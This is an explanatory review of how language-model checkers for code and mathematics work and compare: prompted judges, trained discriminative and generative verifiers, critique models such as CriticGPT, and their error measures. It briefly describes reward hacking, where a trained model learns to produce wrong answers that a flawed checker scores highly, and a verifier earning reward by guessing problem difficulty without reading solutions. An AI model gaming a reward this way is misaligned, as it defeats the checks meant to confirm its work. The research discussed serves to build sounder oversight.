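# Critique models and generative verifiers for code and mathematics, compared with prompted language-model judges

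## What is being checked, and the four kinds of checker

Language models now write programs and solve mathematics problems, but a fair number of their solutions contain errors that are hard to spot. A faulty derivation reads much like a sound one, and a program with a security hole still runs. If the final answer is known, or someone has written tests for the program, ordinary software can check the solution. Often there is no known answer or test, but a second language model can read the problem and the proposed solution and judge whether the solution is right. Any model that does this job is a checker.

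A checker can be a general model prompted to assess the answer, or a model trained for the purpose, which costs more. In 2024 the extra expense looked justified. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained small open models from Google's Gemma family to check school mathematics, and these beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model. But the models that people prompt today are reasoning models, trained to write out long working before they answer. Whether a trained checker is still worth building depends mainly on whether it keeps its advantage over these models.

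Someone first has to decide what counts as correct, because a solution can reach the right answer through an invalid step. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, treat this as the designer's choice: the checker should pass such a solution if only the final answer matters, but not if the reasoning has to be valid, as in a proof.

Checkers have three uses. The first is selection, where a model samples several solutions to the same problem and the checker picks which to keep. The second is reward, where the checker scores a model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Errors do more damage here, because if some kind of wrong answer gets a high score, the model may learn to produce it (reward hacking). The third is helping human reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues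 (2024) at OpenAI had contractors review code written by ChatGPT, at a median of around fifty minutes per answer, and gave some of them a review form that a model had already filled in with comments. These contractors, to whom a score alone would have been of little use, often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a problem *x* is therefore a product:

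*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. At higher values, it produces different solutions to the same problem on different runs, so there are different samples to choose from.

When a prompt contains a problem, a solution and then the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.19 to "No", with the rest spread across other tokens. The 0.8 can serve directly as a score, without sampling a token.

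A developer can train a checker by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the desired response and makes each token in them more probable given the tokens before it. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each one. Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model writes its own, something scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes fine-tuning as working token by token and reinforcement learning from human feedback as working on the whole response. Once trained by either method, a checker can supply the scores for training another model.

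### One wrong answer, checked four ways

In one word problem, Tim cancels a $60-a-month cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10 and Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking them together. Hulu and Disney Plus come to $16 and all three services to $26, so he saves $34 a month. The candidate solution takes 20% off a single $10, as if the problem did not say "each". It gets $8 for the pair and $18 for all three, and so a saving of $42. The error is in how the problem was read, since the arithmetic on every line is correct.

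A prompted judge gets instructions and no training for the task. Zhang and colleagues told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it was a maths teacher, asked it to grade the solution step by step, and required a closing line with Yes or No. A reply might run as follows (it is invented, as an illustration):

> Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, so together they cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. The solution charges $8. Is the answer correct? No.

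*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B, when prompted to judge olympiad proofs, sometimes reproduced a proof's flawed reasoning and then approved the proof. On Tim's bill, a judge making this mistake would take 80% of $10, get $8 again, and answer Yes. To make such mistakes less likely, some people also show the judge a reference solution that they know reaches the right answer.

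A discriminative verifier is a language model trained as a classifier on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. It outputs only a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A sigmoid function converts the logit of one reserved token into this number. Zhang and colleagues obtained a score of 0.999 for Tim's $42, which is wrong, with no text to explain the score.

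A generative verifier, too, learns from solutions of known correctness, but it produces text: first a verification rationale, which is its working, and then a verdict token whose probability is the score. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained passed the first two steps of the solution, marked the $8 as incorrect and set $16 against it, carried the correction through to $34, and ended in "No". It printed its own figures under the label "Expected Answer", which looks as if someone had supplied the answer. Nobody had. Since any single rationale may contain slips, the group by default sampled *K* = 32 of them and averaged:

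score = (1/*K*) × Σ *p*("Yes" | problem, solution, rationale *i*)

The result for Tim's bill was 0.0015. (They call this majority voting, though it is a mean of probabilities and not a count of votes.)

A critic model has learned to write a critique, a text that says what is wrong with an answer. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained worked mostly on code, and attached each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. In that format a critique of Tim's bill, again invented, would look like this:

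> "the bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus costs $10 * 80% = $8"
>
> The $10 is the price of each service. The two cost $20, or $16 with the discount, so the saving is $34.

The critic gives no score and need not give a verdict; the reader decides what to do with its comment. In one of the group's real cases, a program was supposed to open files only inside a directory named /safedir. The program tested whether the file's path began with those characters, and the critic commented that a directory with a similar name would also pass the test. Critics also report bugs that do not exist, and a reviewer who believes such a report may make a mistake he would otherwise have avoided.

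Zhang and colleagues chose Tim's bill to show their method succeeding. Their appendix prints twelve grade-school problems in this style, and in all twelve the generative verifier reaches the right verdict while the discriminative verifier's score falls on the wrong side of one half. A random sample would be unlikely to give such a uniform result, so the cases show what kind of error a written rationale can catch, but not how often it does. Even these hand-picked rationales are not all correct. In one problem, a woman spends 90 minutes of a 7.5-hour job editing a song, and the candidate solution puts the share at 12% when it is 20%. The verifier correctly rejects the solution but also faults a line that contains no error. Its score depends only on the verdict, so wrongly faulting a line doesn't lower the score if the verdict is right.

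The literature divides the kinds somewhat differently. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses "generative verifier" for any model that judges in text, including critics and judges, whether prompted or trained. Lambert treats "LLM-as-a-judge", the usual name for a prompted judge, as another name for generative reward modelling. To tell whether training helps, we have to keep prompted and trained models separate, so it is better to reserve "generative verifier" for models trained to verify.

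### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a checker goes through 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions | 12 | 28 | 40 |

False rejection is the share of correct solutions that the checker rejects, here 3 of 60, or 5%. False acceptance is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 12 of 40, or 30%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted (95%) and the share of wrong solutions rejected (70%), which is 82.5%.

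Plain accuracy would be 85 out of 100, but it is more misleading because it depends on the share of solutions that are correct. A checker that accepts everything has a plain accuracy of 60% on this set, and would have 90% on a set where 90 of the 100 solutions were correct. Its balanced accuracy is 50% on both. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs that language models write, doubles balanced accuracy and subtracts 100, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The invented checker scores 65.

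Someone who plans to use the accepted solutions will want to know what fraction of them are correct. This is precision, here 57 of 69, or 82.6%. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtract the solving model's own accuracy from precision and call the difference verifier gain, which is 22.6 points in this example. Verifier gain approximates the improvement from resampling until the checker accepts a solution, with no limit on attempts. Precision changes with the difficulty of the problems even when the checker stays the same. If only 20 of 100 solutions are correct, this checker, at the same error rates, accepts 19 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 44%, while its balanced accuracy is still 82.5%.

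All of these measures require a cut-off between accepting and rejecting. If a verifier outputs scores, somebody has to choose the cut-off, such as 0.5. Raising it produces fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

A checker's cut-off doesn't matter when the checker is used to choose among samples. In best-of-N, the model samples N solutions, the checker scores them all, and only the top-scoring one counts. If the correct solution scores 0.3 and every other solution scores 0.2, the checker picks the correct one even if its cut-off would have rejected them all. With a perfect checker, best-of-N accuracy equals the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, which is the highest accuracy any method of picking one of the N can reach. Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single sampled solution, involves no checker. Self-consistency, an alternative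 to best-of-N that also needs no checker, samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. When most of the samples overlook "each" in the same way, it returns $42, whereas a good checker could still pick a single sample that answers $34.

On college mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the solving model that Zhang and colleagues used had a Pass@1 of 47.6%. Best-of-32 reached 53.0% with a discriminative verifier and 56.1% with a generative one. That three-point difference is a real gain, but much smaller than the 0.999 and 0.0015 in the example of Tim's bill suggest.

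A checker that samples text can also give different verdicts on the same input. Naik and colleagues gave a judge each proof three times with the same prompt and recorded how often all three verdicts matched. They call this rate self-consistency, but that term already has a different established meaning, so repeatability is a safer name.

The most confusing term in this literature is "positive", which papers use in two opposite ways. For Lu and colleagues, and for Gupta and Joshi, a positive is a solution that passes, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the checker accepts. Studies of error-finding tend to count a detected error as the positive. McAleese and colleagues liken catching a known bug to recall, and *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) reports precision and recall for the errors found. Naik and colleagues also use this second convention, and report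 that the false negative rates of small open models average 13.3 points above those of frontier models. This means that the small models accept more flawed proofs, but a reader used to Lu and colleagues' convention would think they reject more good ones. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion, so they are preferable even when a paper uses other terms. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

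## Training a verifier from known final answers

Many collections of mathematics problems come with an answer key. A short program can label a solution correct or wrong by comparing its last line with the key, so nobody has to read the working. These labels are the easiest supervision to obtain for a verifier, and GenRM, the recipe that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2024, needs little else. The model learns to judge a solution with a Yes or No, and in the fuller form it learns to write a verification rationale first.

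### Learning to answer Yes or No

The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, and a program labeled each solution by its final answer. Zhang and colleagues kept at most 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions per problem, for a total of at most about 230,000. They also balanced the training set so that half of its solutions were correct. Gemini solved about 73% of the test problems with a single solution, and on an unbalanced set with that share of correct solutions, a verifier could be right nearly three times in four by judging every solution correct.

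Each training example consists of the problem *x*, the solution *y* and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the model has to produce one token. Fine-tuning minimises

*L*(verify) = −Σ log *p*("Yes" | *x*, *y*) − Σ log *p*("No" | *x*, *y*)

where the first sum runs over the correct solutions and the second over the wrong ones. The score for a new solution is then

score(*x*, *y*) = *p*("Yes" | *x*, *y*)

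This direct verifier writes no working, and it is barely different from a discriminative verifier. If all tokens except "Yes" and "No" have negligible probability, the softmax reduces to

*p*("Yes") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*(Yes) − *z*(No))))

where *z* is a token's logit. That is a sigmoid, the function a discriminative verifier uses, applied to the gap between two logits instead of to a single one. It is no surprise, then, that the direct verifier did only as well as the discriminative one in the group's tests, or slightly better. Representing the verdict as a word gains very little by itself. What it does is leave the model able to write, and the recipe uses this ability in two ways.

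One is to keep teaching the model to solve problems while it learns to check them. The joint loss is

*L* = *L*(verify) + λ × *L*(solve)

where *L*(solve) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on correct solutions, given only the problem, and λ sets how much it counts. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 1/4 on GSM8K. Compared with training on verification alone (λ = 0), the joint loss gave better verifiers on every task they tried, though too large a λ made them worse again. The benefit also ran the other way. After training on both, the model was more likely to produce at least one correct solution among its samples than after training on solutions alone. The other use of the ability to write is the rationale, and it accounts for most of GenRM's advantage.

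### Rationales written with a reference solution in view

An answer key can be used to label solutions as right or wrong, but it contains no explanations for a verifier to learn to imitate. People could write them, but that is expensive. A cheaper method is to prompt a model to check each solution step by step, then keep its rationale if its verdict matches the label.

This kind of filter works fairly well for solutions, because a faulty derivation seldom reaches exactly $34 by luck. But a verdict has only two possible values, so a worthless rationale ends in the right one half the time. Suppose a model checks 100 wrong solutions, finds the real error in 20 of them and guesses on the other 80. About 40 of the guesses will be "No", the correct verdict, so the filter will keep about 60 rationales. About 40 of those will either explain nothing or describe an error that isn't there, so a verifier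 trained on the full set would mainly learn to produce text that resembles checking.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Gemini the problem, the solution to be graded and a reference solution, and told it to use the reference to find any erroneous step. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the right final answer. On Tim's bill, a reference that gives $16 for the pair of services makes the $8 error easier to spot. They then dropped the rationales with the wrong verdict, as before. The verifier never saw the reference during fine-tuning. Its prompt held the problem, the solution and the words "Let's verify step by step", and the target was the rationale followed by the Yes/No question and the verdict. If the reference had stayed in the prompt, the verifier would have learned to rely on something it will not have in use.

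The reference makes the verdict filter even weaker, since Gemini could now get most verdicts right just by comparing the two final answers. So the improvement presumably comes from the reference's worked lines, which show where the candidate went wrong. The odd label "Expected Answer" in the trained verifier's output comes from Gemini's prompt, which used it for the reference. Gemini's rationales repeated the label, and the verifier learned to write it too and to work out the expected line itself.

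The labels are sometimes wrong, because the answer-checking program may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format or accept a solution that reaches the right number by invalid steps. To reduce these errors, Zhang and colleagues used a solution's rationales only if more than half of them agreed with the program. This filter removes doubtful cases without correcting their labels. If most of Gemini's rationales identify invalid steps in a solution with the right answer, the filter drops that solution instead of relabeling it "wrong", so the verifier is not trained to reject such solutions. This method will probably be of little help to someone who needs valid reasoning as well as right answers.

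The verdict filter also takes no account of where a rationale puts the error, so misplaced criticisms like the one in the song-editing problem can get into the training data. Averaging over several rationales softens the effect of such slips. Suppose a verifier writes *K* = 4 rationales for a wrong solution, and one of them misses the error. If the four probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the score is

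(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.31

A single rationale would have had a one-in-four chance of giving 0.9. But averaging can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes in most of its rationales. On a problem about the equation of a line, harder than anything in its training set, the verifier gave a wrong solution an average of 0.438 over 32 rationales. That is just below one half, so quite a few of the rationales must have leaned towards "Yes".

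### Results on the tests of 2024

On the GSM8K test set, a verifier built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose among 16 Gemini solutions to each problem, which raised the share of problems solved from 73% with a single solution to 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. Choosing among 32 solutions raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. The verifier matched the discriminative verifier's accuracy with five solutions instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer, though this comparison excludes the compute used to write the rationales.

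The largest gain, from 5% to 45.3%, came on two word puzzles. In one, the model strings together the last letters of a list of words, and in the other it sorts a list alphabetically. The verifiers, built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. A program, rather than a model, wrote the training rationales as error-free checklists, with checks such as whether "courage" and "cell" are in the right order. With this training, the verifier chose almost as well as a perfect checker would have. The puzzles show what the method can do when the rationales contain no mistakes and every check is trivial, neither of which is true in mathematics.

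All of these gains are measured against the accuracy of a single sampled solution, so they include the improvement that any decent method of choosing among samples would have given. The results on MMLU's mathematics questions, again with verifiers trained on grade-school problems, make it possible to separate that improvement from what the verifier itself adds.

| MMLU subject | Single solution | Points added by a discriminative verifier | Further points from a generative verifier |
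|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 12.1 | 3.5 |

In abstract algebra, the generative verifier improves on a single solution by 15.6 points, but a discriminative verifier, which writes no rationale, improves on it by 12.1. In elementary mathematics, the rationales account for half a point of an eleven-point gain. The generative verifier's lead grows as the questions get harder and less like the training problems. This would be expected if the discriminative verifier partly learns what wrong grade-school solutions look like, while the generative verifier learns to check solutions line by line, which transfers better to new problems. However, four subjects without margins of error are weak evidence of a trend.

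The ablations, which removed or varied one ingredient at a time, support the account of the rationales. Verifiers did considerably better when trained on rationales that Gemini wrote with the reference in view than on those it wrote without one. Several different rationales per solution worked better than one, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rationales' errors partly cancel, so the verifier doesn't memorise any of them. More solutions per problem and larger verifiers also helped. At inference, averaging just two sampled rationales beat using the single rationale that the verifier writes at temperature zero.

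### The comparison with a prompted judge

The judge in these mathematics tests was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote 32 rationales for each solution and took the majority verdict. On GSM8K, the trained verifiers beat it at all three sizes, the smallest of which had 2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues concluded that generative verifiers have to be trained. The verifiers' advantage could not have come from training data written by a stronger model, as small models' gains often do, because the judge itself wrote the rationales they were trained on.

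The verifiers learned from the answer key, which supplied the labels and, through the reference solutions, the content of the rationales. Gemini as a judge had no reference or worked examples. It was also grading its own solutions, and a model that overlooks the word "each" when solving may well overlook it again when checking. The verifiers had trained on thousands of mistakes by the same solver. This advantage is fair, since anyone building a checker for a particular solver will have it too. But it means the result is too narrow to establish that prompting doesn't work, and shows only that training with an answer key helps on familiar material.

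The scoring also favoured the verifiers. The judge's 32 verdicts on each solution were reduced to a single Yes or No, so a solution with 31 votes for "Yes" tied with one that had 17. When a checker has to pick the best of 16 solutions and most of them pass, such ties discard much of the information in its verdicts. The verifiers averaged probabilities and could rank every solution. Ranking solutions by their share of the judge's "Yes" votes would have taken no extra computation, but unfortunately the comparison didn't include this. Prompted judges can produce graded scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method that repeats each evaluation eight times to get fine-grained scores from models with no training for the task. The comparison also used only one judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which predates reasoning models.

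Two months after GenRM, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reported a comparison that removes several of these doubts. The judge and the trained model both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and each had 32 votes. The task was slightly different. The model saw two responses and had to pick the better one, so guessing scores 50%. The training pairs came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning in mathematics, code and logic. The test pairs came from a held-out part of UltraInteract and from RewardBench, a separate collection that also covers chat and safety.

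| | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Same model after training | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

Training raised the verifier's score by 21 points on material similar to its training data and by about half as much on unfamiliar reasoning problems, but slightly lowered it outside reasoning. A conventional reward model without text output reached about 94% on the held-out pairs, higher than the verifier before or after training, but did worse than chance on the reasoning part of RewardBench. So, as on MMLU, the written rationale helped mainly on problems unlike the training data.

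Mahan and colleagues also tested the verdict filter on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. They trained the model on its own rationales, keeping only those that had picked the right response. It scored 67.4%, which did not improve on the prompted judge's 67.75%. The score rose to 73.9% when they used the rejected rationales too. They paired a rationale that ended in the right choice with one that ended in the wrong choice, and trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. A rationale that reached the right choice by luck can still get into such a pair, but the model now also learns to avoid rationales that end in the wrong choice.

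When Mahan and colleagues told the rationale writer which response was better, the trained model did well on pairs like those in its training set but fell below the untrained judge on RewardBench. This seems to conflict with GenRM's results, since its rationale writer also had the answer and its verifiers coped well with harder mathematics. Mahan and colleagues suspect that rationales written with the answer known differ too much from what the model would write unaided. The kind of hint may also matter. A writer given only the verdict has to invent a justification for it, whereas one given a reference solution can check each line against it. Neither group tested this, but a builder who can choose would do better to show the writer a worked solution.

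### Critiques that feed a separate score

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, released the same month as GenRM, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) proposed another way to let a checker write before it scores. Their model first writes a critique of a response. Then the reward head, a small network added on top of the language model, computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. Unlike GenRM's score, this one does not come from a "Yes" token and need not be a probability.

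The training data held pairs of responses to the same prompt. Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model than the ones in training, chose the better response of each pair and wrote a critique of both. The training then had three steps. The model learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the large model's critiques. Next it wrote critiques of its own for all the responses, and these replaced the large model's. Finally the group added the reward head and trained everything together on the loss

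*L* = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻) + λ × *L*(critique)

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the better and the worse response, and σ is the sigmoid function. The first term pushes the two scores apart. The second keeps the model able to write critiques, so λ has a different job here from the one in GenRM, where it weights practice in solving.

On RewardBench, models with critiques picked the better response more often than reward models without them, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. When used to choose among 16 responses to open-ended requests, they raised the rate at which the chosen response beat a fixed competitor by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. When Ankner and colleagues left the large model's critiques in place instead of replacing them in the second training step, the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points, more than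 its original advantage. A reward head trained only on excellent critiques apparently works poorly with the mediocre ones it gets later. Similarly, when Mahan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model entirely on GPT-4's rationales, it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback, worse than with no training.

Averaging over several critiques did little for these models. Reasoning was the only one of RewardBench's four categories to improve, by at most 0.70 points. Within that category, accuracy rose steadily only for short responses, and for longer ones it declined after eight critiques. GenRM benefited far more from repeated sampling, but its grade-school problems have definite answers that a second check may get right. Critiques of a chat response are less able to converge because the right answer is less definite.

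For mathematics with an answer key, GenRM's design is the more convenient of the two. The verdict, rationale and solution are all text, so one loss trains all three, and the rationales don't have to come from a model stronger than the judge. Zhang and colleagues also object that the other method's critiques were not filtered for correctness, which would be a serious weakness on reasoning problems. That method's reward head makes more sense when answers can't simply be marked right or wrong and the available data are preferences between two responses.

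### What later work changed

Others at first kept this method and improved its components. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on rationales from GPT-4o, and found that a fine-tuned verifier consistently outperformed an untuned one while needing much less computation. Part of that gain may come from GPT-4o, which is stronger than the models trained on its rationales.

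In April 2025, *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) made a larger change by training a verifier without supplied rationales, so nobody had to write them, with or without a reference. It used reinforcement learning, starting from a reasoning model. A solver wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a program labelled them, as in GenRM, by comparing their final answers with the key. The verifier wrote its own working, of any length, and received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. Luck is also less of a problem, because working that amounts to a guess is punished as often as it is rewarded, and over many attempts training favours working that reliably leads to the right verdict.

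However, a verifier trained this way can earn its reward on some problems without reading the solution. If a problem is so easy that all 16 solutions are correct, or so hard that all are wrong, the verifier only has to judge the problem's difficulty. Shi and Jin removed both kinds of problem, and a run that kept them did clearly worse. The same problem needs to appear with both correct and wrong solutions, so balancing the two across the whole training set, as GenRM does, would not have prevented this.

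On solutions to the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the verifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% at the start of training to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that served as the prompted judge, reached 80.9%. Shi and Jin had used these problems to choose which version of the verifier to keep, so the 2025 competition is the fairer test. On the 2025 problems, the verifier's accuracy levelled off at about 96% with many verdicts per solution. o1-mini reached 75.3%, possibly without repeated sampling. The trained verifier therefore still had an advantage over a prompted reasoning model, at least over this small, early one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

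Later papers also extended GenRM's joint training. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) trains a single model as both solver and generative verifier, using the solutions that reinforcement learning already produces to train the verifier. The resulting model made better use of extra computation than the same solver prompted as a judge. *RL Tango* (2025) keeps the solver and verifier as separate models and alternates between training them, both with reinforcement learning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model only to check its own solutions, and this alone made it better at solving problems. Zhang and colleagues had seen solving improve when they mixed the two tasks.

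The plain Yes-or-No verifier is still in use, probably because it needs so little compute. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) omits the rationales and uses a verifier's confidence as a training reward in settings where the verifier can compare a response with a reference answer. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (September 2026) scores solutions by the probability of "Yes" as the first token. Its 7-billion-parameter verifier was trained on 31,701 labeled solutions in a single pass.

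## Training a code critic from human reviewers' judgements

Most requests for code come without an automatic way to check the answer. Correct programs can look very different from each other, and few people write tests for the code they ask a chatbot to produce. A developer can instead pay people to review the code and train a critic model on their judgements. But reviewers miss bugs, and a reviewer who overlooks one won't mention it in a critique he writes for the model to imitate. When he compares two critiques, he may even mark down the one that mentions the bug, because he thinks the bug is made up.

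### Imitating written critiques

OpenAI's earlier critic models reviewed summaries. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote questions about stories and articles, a model answered them, and people wrote critiques of the answers. One story, about a king, is set in the video game Minecraft. The answer described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game.

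The group used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to write such critiques. The same model also learned to answer the questions, to say Yes or No when asked whether an answer had a flaw, and to judge whether a critique was helpful. Its score for the Yes-or-No tasks was

score = *p*("Yes") / (*p*("Yes") + *p*("No"))

which is almost the score that GenRM adopted two years later.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped people who were asked to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who saw eight of the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. To check whether they were just accepting false criticisms, the group also used summaries in which the writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded it. Reviewers with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without help. Most of the extra criticisms were also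 valid, since the writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, against 73% of the others'.

The trained model gave helpful critiques more often than a prompted model built from the same pretrained model, though the prompted model did surprisingly well without training in the task. Human critiques were still clearly better than either model's. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model trained by imitation has no obvious way to surpass the people it imitates. The models could also often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to identify the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear evidence that this gap shrinks as models get larger.

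### Planting bugs for the critic to find

McAleese and colleagues moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing code, and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family. The main novelty was the large-scale use of hidden flaws in its training data.

A contractor first took a program that ChatGPT had written and edited a subtle bug into it. In one program, ChatGPT had written `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]` to create *n* separate empty lists, and the contractor changed it to `[ [] ] * n`. For *n* = 3, both versions print three empty lists, but the second holds the same list three times, so adding an item to one adds it to all. The contractor then described the bug as if he had just caught it in a review. He was also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and to try something trickier if the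 critic caught it every time. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find.

The same contractor next ranked four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from his own description. He rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed any other severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem. In the group's example, the bug is a shared list, and one critique complains that the function's name is not very descriptive. A reviewer who hadn't noticed the bug might accept that as a fair comment on a sound program, but the contractor knows at once what the critique missed because he planted the bug.

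Judging by the published token counts, the data covered about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones. The group trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings. This model reads a critique and outputs a number that predicts how highly a person would rank it, so the group could score new critiques without asking anyone. The group then trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the model.

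In use, the critic did not simply write one critique. Each comment begins with a quotation from the program, so the software could force another comment by adding the marker that opens a quotation. It began with four critiques and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. It then extended each of these in four different ways, which gave eight more critiques, and repeated this step until it had done it three times. The total was 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. From these it chose the critique with the highest value of

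reward + bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger bonus per highlight favors longer critiques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique has a reward of 2.0 and highlights two passages, while another has a reward of 1.7 and highlights four. The shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 2.1 if the bonus is 0.1, but the longer one wins by 2.5 to 2.4 if the bonus is 0.2. McAleese and colleagues normally used a setting that produced four highlights on average.

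### The same model, trained and prompted

The prompted judge was ChatGPT, which started from the same checkpoint as CriticGPT and received the same prompt, one the group had tuned by hand for ChatGPT. Both models caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, and CriticGPT missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT. On these bugs, contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years of Python experience. McAleese and colleagues think some people must be able to beat the models. They attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mostly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

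Preferences were closer on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier contractor had already caught.

| Critiques of natural errors | Preferred in |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a human reviewer | 62.8% of cases |
| CriticGPT over prompted ChatGPT | 62.7% of cases |
| A human reviewer with CriticGPT over one without | 60.4% of cases |

The two nearly equal figures at the top have caused some confusion, but both are correct and describe different comparisons. The abstract of McAleese and colleagues gives 63% as the rate at which people preferred model-written critiques to human ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives 63% as the rate at which trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Only the comparison with ChatGPT bears on whether training helps.

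McAleese and colleagues compared trained and prompted models of several sizes and extrapolated the trend for the prompted ones. They estimated that a prompted model would need around 30 times more pretraining compute to match the trained critic, even with the critic's search switched off. They call the extrapolation naive, and it is based on planted bugs, which closely resemble the critic's training data. On natural errors, the critic without search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, so there is little reason to expect an advantage of that size there.

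The comparison was unfair to the critic in one respect, though, because the production version of ChatGPT had received much more training after the shared checkpoint. When the group trained another version of ChatGPT on a smaller budget, close to the critic's, CriticGPT without search found more of the natural errors and made fewer false claims than this version did. So a model learns something from critique data that it doesn't learn from general chatbot training.

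Much of the benefit appears to come from the planted bugs. A critic trained only on rankings of critiques of unaltered code did far worse on both planted and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model's training data noisy. Their measurements of agreement support this explanation. But if they left out the altered programs without replacing them, the weaker critic also trained on less than half as many programs. GPT-4, prompted to answer the contractors' questions, evaluated this critic instead of people.

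The group then tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic may have picked out the worse answers, and its critiques may have helped people see what was wrong with them, but the experiment can't separate these two effects. Some contractors may also have believed a mistaken critique.

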